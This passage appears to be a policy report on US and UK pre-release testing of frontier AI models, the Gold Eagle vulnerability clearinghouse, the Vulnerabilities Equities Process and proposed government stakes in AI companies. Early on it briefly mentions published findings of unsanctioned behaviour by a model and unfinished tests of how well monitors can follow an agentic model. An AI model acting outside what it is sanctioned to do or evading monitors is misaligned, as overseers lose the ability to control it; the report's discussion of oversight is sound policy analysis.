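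This defence is fair on capabilities. The leading companies tend to reach similar levels within months of each other, so a test of Astra gives ministers some idea of what Mythos 5.1 can do. The defence is much weaker on safeguards and misbehaviour, which differ from one company's models to another's. AISI had published findings on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5, and a test of an OpenAI model could not show whether Anthropic had fixed the problem.

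The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members were away.

Later in September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same week. The report was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week arguing for AISI to play a leading role in AI safety.

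The White House dropped the request within about three weeks. The Straits Times reported the reversal on 12 October, citing the Telegraph (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the same day that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models before release. When Bloomberg asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

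### Whether to test at home first

The American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This aim is reasonable because a model like Mythos 5.1 may find unknown flaws in the software that runs American banks or power stations, and everyone who has the model can look for them. Even a close ally might prefer to keep such a flaw secret for its own spies to use. Each extra copy or account also gives thieves another target.

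The argument is strongest for a model that only a few organisations will ever use. It is weaker for one about to go on general sale, since foreign governments will be able to use it within days. AISI would also be using the model mainly for testing, and it had handled earlier Anthropic models without any publicly known leak.

If governments test a model one after another, the second may not have enough time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its planned launch, and each government needs 20 days to test it. If they test at the same time, both finish with ten days left for repairs. If AISI has to wait for the Americans to finish, it gets only ten days, and the developer has no time to fix anything AISI finds. When AISI tested Astra, it reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it did not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when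 it acts as an agent.

A delay also gives allies less time to prepare. The loss is limited because when Americans find and repair a flaw in a widely used operating system, British users get the repair too. But nobody in Washington is likely to search the British government's own software. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. A country that has to wait for new models will take longer to find such weaknesses, and attackers may find them first.

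Excluding British testers also removes an independent check. The US government keeps its framework secret and wants to use the models it reviews. AISI has its own interests, since ministers treat it as a source of British influence, but it publishes much more. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only the US government would review frontier models. If that happened, outsiders would lose one of the few government sources they could compare with an American decision.

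A better arrangement would let both governments test a model at the same time, unless it has found a specific and serious flaw in American systems. That exception could end when the flaw is patched. The US government would keep most of the protection it wanted, and AISI would normally have the full testing period.

### Is this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The think tank describes the export-control order against Anthropic as an implied threat to other AI companies, and says OpenAI accepted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later because it understood that threat. It sees the same pattern in February, when OpenAI signed a contract for classified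 Pentagon work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI describes its cooperation as voluntary, and a good deal of evidence supports that description. The company gave uncertainty about Sol's abilities as one of its own reasons for a phased release. It slowed Astra and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over its own safety concerns, and Altman had joined other executives in calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, before there was an executive order. Companies that restrict or delay models on their own may well agree when officials ask for a short delay. They may also want to keep good relations with the government, which is a large customer, or to help write the rules.

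These motives can exist together, so it is more useful to ask what each company would have done without the request. Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, and the company criticised the process in its announcement. Prudence may explain why OpenAI had strong safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the company dropped its plan and waited until 8 July for approval that no law required. Given the dates, OpenAI probably feared ending up like Anthropic, though this is an inference.

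The British episode supports the same conclusion, though with less certainty. Anthropic had given AISI earlier models, and it had foreign partners in Project Glasswing who wanted access. Excluding all of them from Mythos 5.1 made little commercial sense unless the company thought the US government expected it. Developers had always shared models with AISI voluntarily, yet British ministers had to lobby the White House to restore AISI's access.

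The GPT-5.6 preview seems to have been de facto licensing, but it doesn't establish that every later release needed permission. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether the government approved Astra and each of the September releases or only looked at them while the companies kept to their own schedules. No developer is publicly known to have launched a model over an official objection, which would be a much better test. If one did and nothing happened to it, the think tank's case would be considerably weaker.

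## Gold Eagle, the government clearinghouse for software flaws

Giving defenders early access to a model helps only if someone repairs the flaws they find. The government's main effort to speed up repairs is Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. It collects reports of software flaws, removes duplicates, checks the rest and coordinates repairs. Hendrix and Faler noted in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that companies and researchers had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025.

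### Who runs it

The order made the Treasury responsible for setting up the clearinghouse. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that the Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA). The Treasury is an unusual choice, since Congress gave CISA the job of warning people about software flaws. One reason for the choice is that large banks were among the first companies to use Claude Mythos Preview. CISA says it helps run the programme, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency was in charge day to day.

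Most of Gold Eagle's members are unknown. The White House (2026) described them only as open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies. Anthropic has said it will take part. Membership is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. CISA sets deadlines for installing patches, from three days for the most dangerous flaws to 60 for minor ones, but only civilian federal agencies have to meet them.

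### One flaw, from report to repair

Suppose a researcher asks an AI model to examine a free software library that opens X-ray images. Two volunteers maintain the library, and hundreds of hospitals use products that contain it. The model finds a flaw that would let an attacker take over a computer by sending it a doctored image.

If the researcher published the flaw immediately, hospitals and attackers would learn of it at the same time. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to write a patch before anyone publishes the details. When a flaw affects many companies' products, or the maintainers don't answer, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. The main American coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which depends on federal money.

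The researcher sends the center a report through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a website where researchers, software makers and coordinators can discuss a flaw privately. VINCE dates from 2020, although White House officials presented it as new, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. On 14 August, CISA and the Treasury released a new tool, also called Gold Eagle. According to ExecutiveGov, it takes in large numbers of AI-assisted reports, screens them and removes duplicates. Reports that pass become cases in VINCE.

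Screening is necessary because an AI model can describe a nonexistent flaw in convincing detail. A checker can test the X-ray report by building the doctored image and seeing whether the attack works. If three other people have found the same flaw with similar models, the volunteers should receive one report instead of four. Carnegie Mellon told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that AI would also help rank the reports before they reach the center's analysts.

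The ranking depends on how easily an attacker could use the flaw, how many computers are exposed, and whether hackers are already exploiting it. The government's threat intelligence can help answer the last question. But a single national ranking can't suit everyone, because the X-ray flaw, for example, is urgent for a hospital but irrelevant to most banks.

The center then passes the flaw to the two volunteers, who have to write the patch. A White House official said that engineers from industry and government would help with repairs. When the volunteers publish the patch, they also publish the flaw's number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Each publicly known flaw has its own number, so a hospital, its suppliers and its security software can all identify it the same way. The nonprofit Mitre maintains the catalogue with federal funding. Security leaders at a 2026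 conference called the system "weirdly fragile", according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026).

The hospitals are still exposed until each company that built the library into a product issues an update and each hospital installs it. Some hospitals won't know they have the library. That happened in 2021 with Log4j, a free logging tool hidden inside many commercial products, and CISA and the industry spent months finding and fixing the affected software. Gold Eagle is supposed to tell operators which flaws affect them and what to do. In July, its administrators were still building a way to send out this information without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

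### The experts' doubts

The government does not appear to have published figures for how many reports Gold Eagle has received or confirmed, or how many flaws it has helped to patch. At the launch the government said only that this work had begun. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, wants the government to measure how long repairs took before the programme began, "or nobody will know if it helped".

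In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck, because people still have to do most of the checking and repairing. Anthropic's backlog of reported but unpatched flaws supports this. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks checking is also becoming less of a problem, because organisations using Mythos have got much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. If he is right, Gold Eagle's August tool automates checking, which needs less help than repairs do.

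Volunteer maintainers may see this differently. The developers of curl stopped offering rewards for reported flaws because they received so many poor or fake reports. Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source rewards programme on 1 October for a similar reason, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. A bank with a security team can filter the findings of its own AI models, but a volunteer receives unfiltered reports from strangers. Screening by Gold Eagle could therefore save volunteers a lot of time, and Moussouris agrees that it would be valuable if done well.

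The volunteers benefit only if reports pass through Gold Eagle first, and most probably won't. Lorenc expects people to keep going straight to whoever maintains the software. Gold Eagle also hopes to stop its members from scanning the same programs twice, but it has no influence over researchers who don't belong. Industry had already set up three overlapping schemes by the time it launched:

- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, coordinates the disclosure of flaws in open-source software.
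- Athena, from Chainguard, organises findings for a group that includes Cisco and JPMorgan Chase.
- Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells repairs.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and the government didn't need to step in. He and Lorenc both work for companies that sell security, so they have some interest in a small government role. CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts. A public clearinghouse could also help organizations outside these schemes, such as a small water utility that can't pay IBM for repairs.

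Staffing is a more serious problem. Moussouris says the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, and in the spring the administration proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin did not answer directly when asked at a House hearing in November whether the staff cuts had been a mistake. Stamos would rather rebuild CISA than have the Treasury supervise a new programme. This seems right for most software. The Treasury knows the banks well, but the people who maintain an X-ray library have probably never dealt with it. Many of them have worked with CISA or the center for years.

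Slow handling also makes Gold Eagle more attractive to hackers, because a database of unpatched flaws is a list of ways to break into other people's computers. If 100 genuine flaws arrive each week, the database holds about 200 at any time when repairs take two weeks, and about 1,200 when they take 12. Moussouris asks why anyone would attack a thousand organisations separately when they could steal everything from one. She also points out that CISA left keys to some of its own cloud systems in a public code repository for six months. Officials have said they want to prevent leaks, but SC Media reported in July that they had not explained how they would protect the data.

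Companies also worry about legal liability, because a firm that reports an unpatched flaw in its own product gives the government written proof that it knew about the flaw. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some of this liability, but Congress had extended it only until 30 September 2026. A White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, called for stronger protection for companies that report flaws.

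### The PHP flaws of October

In October, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites, severely strained coordinated disclosure. They let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Two security companies had found them with AI, Calif using OpenAI's models and Google's Wiz using its own. Both companies went straight to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, as Lorenc would have predicted. Gold Eagle is not publicly known to have played any part in what followed.

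The foundation announced the flaws about 18 hours before the patch was due, so that website owners could get ready to install it. Then someone accidentally released a video of the attack. Other people used AI to work out the method from the video more than 12 hours before the patch was due, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours afterwards, and later millions (ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*). The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy had warned that AI agents can build a working attack from small public clues, and that this makes it much harder to keep a flaw secret while maintainers repair it (InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

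Volunteers did much of the repair work, as Sundararajan describes in *Black October*. The first patches did not cover the older versions of PHP that many sites still run, so the security team produced limited emergency fixes for those versions. CISA gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to install the patches and could only encourage everyone else to install them.

Gold Eagle could have helped by supplying engineers to repair the older versions. It could also have noticed that two teams had found the same flaws, although the foundation could see that for itself. But telling more people about the flaws before the patch was ready would have made a leak more likely. For a flaw like this, a clearinghouse is probably most useful after the patch is out, when it can find the hospitals and local governments that haven't installed it.

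Patching in a hurry also has risks. Mother Jones reported that an internal communications system at the NSA failed in November while the agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages the same week. Many people suspected a common cause, though Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and JPMorgan a software bug. A reliable ranking would help because operators who know which patches can wait have time to test them first.

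### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA joined CISA in urging everyone to patch PHP at once. But the agency also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, and a secret flaw in a language that runs most of the world's websites would be extremely useful for that. It has to choose between the two jobs for each flaw. If it tells the software's makers, their fix will protect foreign governments too, but if it keeps the flaw secret, American hospitals and banks stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

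The best-known example of what can go wrong is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA used for years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, after the agency learned that the exploit had probably been stolen. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. An earlier warning would have given the hospitals more time to patch, though the NSA would have lost a valuable source of intelligence.

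Gold Eagle could give the NSA a steady supply of new flaws found outside the agency. The order gives the NSA's director a consulting role in the clearinghouse, but the government does not appear to have said whether the agency's intelligence staff can read reports before a patch exists. The possibility alone could deter a researcher in Germany or Japan, who can report directly to the software's maintainers instead. A published rule barring intelligence staff from reading reports of unpatched flaws would take away little that the NSA has now, and would make the programme easier to trust.

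### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017. The charter covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and it treats a flaw as publicly known once the software's maker has learned of it.

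An agency that has such a flaw notifies a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they disagree, the case goes to a board whose members include the CIA, the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. The board weighs the danger to people who use the software against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work. It also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If the board can't reach a consensus, it votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. When the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the software's maker within seven business days. Each year the board reviews every flaw it has kept secret.

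The charter was written before Gold Eagle existed, so applying it to the clearinghouse or to the review of AI models takes some interpretation.

| How the government learns of the flaw | Does the process apply? |
|---|---|
| A researcher tells both the maintainer and Gold Eagle | No, because the maintainer already knows |
| A researcher tells only Gold Eagle | Unclear: the charter allows agencies to skip the vote for flaws that researchers report for quick disclosure, but doesn't require them to |
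| The NSA finds the flaw while testing a model | Yes, though an agreement with the model's developer could limit what the government discloses |
| A developer finds the flaw and tells the NSA during a review | Probably, with the same limit |

The second row matters most for Gold Eagle. The programme's stated purpose is to get flaws repaired, so sending a researcher's report to a board that might vote to keep the flaw secret would defeat that purpose. The administration could rule this out by promising to report every confirmed flaw to the maintainer.

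The limit in the last two rows comes from a clause in the charter that recognises confidentiality agreements with companies and foreign partners. Executive Order 14409 promises confidentiality to developers who submit a model. The terms probably protect the model and not the flaws it finds in other companies' software, but outsiders can't check because the terms are secret.

The process may also be too slow for the number of flaws that AI models find. The Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through it in fiscal year 2023. A government tester with a model like Mythos Preview could easily find more flaws in a week than the board normally handles in a year. The software's maker doesn't know about a flaw while it waits for a decision, so a backlog has the same effect as deciding to keep every flaw in it secret. The board could avoid this by disclosing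 flaws automatically unless an agency objects within a few days.

AI also weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret. The main argument for secrecy is that nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon, but two teams using different AI models found the PHP flaws independently. During a review, the government and the developer may be the only ones with the new model, so a flaw that only this model can find might stay secret for some weeks. Once the model goes on sale, any customer can look for the same flaw, subject to the model's safeguards. The charter's yearly review is far too slow to respond to that change. A better rule would be to disclose flaws found during a model's review early enough for software makers to patch them before its general release. An agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret for longer would have to persuade the board that other users of the model were unlikely to find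 it.

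## Proposals to give the US government shares in AI companies

In the months when the US government began reviewing frontier models, President Trump, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders all suggested giving the public a stake in the companies that make them. As far as is publicly known, the government had not taken a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any of their main American rivals by early December 2026. The proposals matter to the review because a government that owned part of OpenAI could make money by approving its models and lose money by holding them back.

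### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's offer

Sam Altman seems to have started the discussion. *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing CNBC, traces Trump's interest to a conversation with Altman and reports that Trump and OpenAI by June had been discussing a stake for more than a year. In April, OpenAI published its own proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

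On 5 June, three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner in AI companies. He thought Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success. His model was the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he said had made the country about $50 billion (full transcript in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026)). He also said he had spoken to all the companies, but his remarks surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). He didn't say how large the stakes would be, but supporters in the industry had 1% to 5% in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

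On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. OpenAI wanted other leading American developers to give similar stakes, but it was unclear whether any would. Altman had talked to Trump, the commerce and treasury secretaries, and Sanders, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*. Ziady notes in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that the talks were at an early stage and that a deal might need an act of Congress.

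The shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's fund holds over $89 billion for about 740,000 people, or roughly $120,000 each. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, so a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or only about $184 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would get about $9. A matching stake in Anthropic, which potential investors valued at about the same amount, would raise that to about $18.

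Another difference is that Alaska invests its oil money broadly, so its dividend doesn't depend on any one oil company's share price. A fund that received AI shares and kept them would depend almost entirely on the companies the government reviews.

### Sanders's bill

Sanders wants a much larger share and would make it compulsory. He released the text of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. Any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI would pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, giving the government half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, halving the existing owners' stake. Whenever the company later issued more stock, including to its employees, it would give the government an equal amount.

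The bill covers companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, run AI data centres, make the chips for them or build advanced robots. It would therefore apply to Nvidia as well as chatbot developers. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so Google would have to split its AI business from its search engine, even though the search engine uses the same models.

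A seven-member commission in the Treasury would manage the shares. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the shares and put representatives on company boards. They would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when doing so hurt the company financially. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down as well as profit from it.

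He estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A payout of 5% would be $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 per person. The source of the cash is unclear, because shares produce cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells them. Under the bill, payments to the public need not involve selling shares. OpenAI lost about $21 billion from operations in 2025, according to leaked accounts cited by the Yale lecturer Gautam Mukunda in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, so it cannot afford large dividends.

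Sanders also said that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would still shrink, and so would the payments, which depend on the fund's average market value.

Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The bill partly addresses the risk of companies leaving. A company that moved its legal home overseas through a merger would often still count as American for tax purposes, for example if its old shareholders kept more than half of the new company. But a founder could still start the next company in Canada. A founder who stayed would have a strong reason to keep AI receipts just under $200 million, because the owners would lose half of the company if it crossed that threshold.

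### Anthropic's dividend and the position in late 2026

Anthropic has suggested paying Americans a "digital dividend" from taxes on the AI sector, which would not require the government to own shares. In July a source said that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

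Anthropic's position may have changed since. According to a 19 October headline linked from UNN's *AI giant OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion*, Anthropic wants to transfer 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund". Such a fund would create the same conflict of interest as a government stake only if the government controlled it or collected its returns.

Trump remained interested in government shareholding but vague about it. In an interview published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late November he said he had thought about a stake in Nvidia but hadn't raised it with the company (TASS, *Trump says US could acquire stake in Nvidia*).

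Roll Call judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

A president might try to acquire shares in AI companies without waiting for Congress. By late October the Trump administration had announced 43 deals for shares, or for rights to acquire them, in companies in other industries. Analysts say many of these deals rest on untested legal authority, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

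### The argument for a public share

Sanders's main argument is that the public helped make AI valuable. Developers trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying the people who produced them. That is a good reason for some kind of payment, but it doesn't quite support his bill. Many of those writers and programmers live outside the United States and would get nothing, while an American who has published nothing would get as much as a novelist. The argument also doesn't justify choosing 50% over 5%.

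A better argument is that if AI replaces many workers, their wages will fall while the value of AI companies rises. Shareholders will be partly protected, but many Americans own no shares. A public fund would give everyone some of that protection, and it would pay most when AI companies did best. Shares also gain value long before a company makes a taxable profit, so a fund could benefit from a company like OpenAI years before the government collects tax on its profits.

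A payment of $1,000 a year wouldn't replace a lost salary, and $9 would hardly be noticeable. Shares also wouldn't help with the risks that the government's review is meant to reduce. If a model helped criminals shut down hospitals across the country, its developer's share price would probably collapse, and the fund would lose money just when the public needed it.

### The conflict of interest

Mukunda objects that owning shares would conflict with the government's existing power over releases. Officials had just persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, and if the government owned shares, a decision like that could reduce their value. Once OpenAI was publicly traded, anyone could check the share price daily, but nobody could see an attack that a delay had prevented. Because the United States holds major elections every two years, the party in power would nearly always have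 a reason to keep the price up. Officials reviewing a model would know this without being told.

As evidence, he cites Solyndra, a solar cell maker that failed after receiving a government loan guarantee. Republicans used the failure against President Obama in the 2012 election. The same loan office had backed Tesla, which became one of the world's most valuable companies, but Obama got little political credit for it. A loan also ends when the borrower repays it, while a government could hold shares indefinitely.

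The government is also a customer of OpenAI, which makes the conflict worse. With a stake in the company, one administration could approve a model, buy it for its agencies, and profit when the sale raised the share price.

The table shows how much the public would lose if a government decision cut OpenAI's valuation by a tenth. It uses the March valuation, which was current when OpenAI made its offer, and the November valuation reported in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

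| OpenAI's valuation | Public share | Value of the share | Loss if the valuation falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | 5% | $42.6 billion | $4.26 billion |
| $852 billion | 50% | $426 billion | $42.6 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | 5% | $62.5 billion | $6.25 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | 50% | $625 billion | $62.5 billion |

A loss of $4.26 billion is less than a thousandth of annual federal spending, so a 5% stake would probably influence officials more through bad headlines than through the budget. Sanders's fund is different because voters would receive money from it. If a strict safety rule cut the value of all the companies in his $7 trillion fund by a tenth, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person, or $400 for a family of four. A politician who supported the rule would have to defend that cut at the next election.

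A small stake could discourage the government from needlessly delaying a review, because it would share in the shareholders' losses. This incentive would not reflect the losses of defenders waiting for the model.

Mukunda also suspects that OpenAI wants protection. It had promised to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, and a government that owned shares would find it harder to let the company fail. This is plausible, though the only evidence is that OpenAI would benefit. The talks began long before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so the offer was probably not just a response to the review. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Reuters that a government stake taken before OpenAI's stock market listing could ease investors' worries about American regulation. Investors would have little reason to feel reassured unless they expected a government shareholder to regulate more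 gently, or at least more predictably.

### What the safeguards would change

Supporters of public ownership could try to reduce the conflict in several ways.

| Safeguard | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Control through shareholder votes | The government's gain or loss when the price moves |
| A fund kept apart from the reviewers | The reviewers' responsibility for the fund's returns | A president with influence over both |
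| Equal percentages of all large developers | Most of the reason to favour one of them over another | A reason to favour them all over newcomers and other industries |
| Taxes on profits instead of shares | The tie to one company's share price | An interest in the industry's profits |

Non-voting shares would not address Mukunda's worry, which is about money. They would also defeat half of Sanders's purpose, because he wants the government to have votes so it can block harmful decisions.

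Sanders's bill does the most to separate the fund from politics. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not take a job with one for five years afterwards. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They would have to publish their votes every quarter, and could not use the fund to rescue a failing company. But the bill puts the commission inside the Treasury, one of the three departments that Executive Order 14409 made responsible for setting up the review. Congress could easily move the commission elsewhere, but would find it much harder to stop voters from blaming the president for a smaller payment.

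Equal stakes would remove the government's financial reason to favor one company it partly owns over another, but not its reason to favor those companies over the rest. Suppose the government owns 5% of OpenAI only, and delays a model from Anthropic. If customers switch and $50 billion of Anthropic's value moves to OpenAI, the government gains $2.5 billion. If it owns 5% of both companies, its gain on one cancels its loss on the other. But if a startup in which it has no stake takes $50 billion of value from OpenAI, the government loses $2.5 billion, or $25 billion if it owns half of OpenAI. It would then have a financial reason to delay the startup's models.

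The best reply to Mukunda is the comparison with corporate tax. The government already benefits when companies prosper, because it taxes their profits at a federal rate of 21%. If OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion reflected its future profits after tax, the tax on those profits would be worth about $226 billion, more than five times as much as a 5% stake. The true figure would be lower, since OpenAI can deduct past losses and may earn some profits abroad. Even so, a 5% stake might add only modestly to the government's existing financial interest.

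Taxes give the government a reason to want a profitable AI industry but, unlike a stake in OpenAI alone, little reason to care which company wins. When a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the Treasury can collect from Anthropic what it no longer collects from OpenAI. Taxes also have no daily share price and give the government no board seat.

For this reason, Anthropic's dividend looks like a better way to share the gains than OpenAI's offer or Sanders's bill. It also suits Anthropic's owners, who would keep all their shares and might pay little until the company made large profits. If a special AI tax funded the dividend, voters would still have a visible financial interest in AI profits. Congress could weaken that interest by funding the dividend from general revenue instead.

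If the government accepted shares, it could sell them gradually and invest the proceeds broadly, as Alaska does with its oil money. Each sale would reduce the conflict of interest, but also the public's special stake in AI's success and any power to influence the companies by voting.

### Power over the company

A government shareholder could also be too demanding. With half the votes, Sanders's commission could block almost any decision that needed shareholders' approval. He expects it to use this power for workers and public safety, but a later president and Congress could appoint people with other aims. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude, the company was able to refuse and go to court, which would be harder for a company whose largest shareholder was the government.

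With 5% of the votes, the government couldn't control a company, but the company could still trade shares for favourable treatment. Describing the Intel deal to reporters, Trump said, "we'll help you, but you have to give us 10 percent of the company." A developer waiting for approval of a new model badly needs the government's help. Because the review framework is secret, if officials approved the model soon after the developer offered shares, outsiders could not tell whether the offer had made a difference. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 six days after OpenAI's offer became public, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI received anything in return.

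If OpenAI gave the government a 5% stake, its competitors might feel pressure to do the same, because a company that declined would have to wonder how officials would treat its next release. If the government had owned part of OpenAI when the export-control order took Fable 5 off the market, it would have profited from customers who switched to OpenAI, and Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to doubt the official explanation.

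A company without a government shareholder could also pay more to borrow. Lenders might charge OpenAI less interest because they assume the government would rescue it. On a debt of $100 billion, a difference of half a percentage point in the interest rate comes to $500 million a year. Sanders's ban on rescues covers only money in the fund, so lenders could still expect Congress to pay for a rescue with other money.

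A company without a government stake could have an advantage abroad. Mukunda argues that foreigners would see a partly state-owned OpenAI as an arm of the American government. In June, after the order against Anthropic, France's domestic intelligence service moved to replace software from Palantir, and the French prime minister warned against relying on a partner that could turn off access. The Forrester analyst expected other governments to demand similar stakes as a condition of selling in their countries. If ten of them each obtained 5% of OpenAI, they would together own half of it, and security agencies in several of those countries would also want to test its models.

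## What happened when governments regulated companies they owned

Mukunda's warning about government stakes in AI companies is a prediction, but governments already regulate many organisations they own. The best statistics come from American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, which have little in common with OpenAI. General Motors, Intel and China's internet companies are closer to the AI proposals because the state acquired shares in private businesses, but it is harder to tell what difference the shares made.

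### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they examined 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of them. The comparisons adjusted for factors such as facility size, past violations, state, and local income and unemployment.

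They expected public facilities to break the rules more often, because a private utility can usually pass the cost of better equipment on to its customers, while a public one needs politicians to approve higher bills. They also expected regulators to punish public facilities less. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the residents the regulator is supposed to protect, and a public agency has a better chance of getting legislators or judges to overturn the penalty.

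| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the Clean Air Act rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
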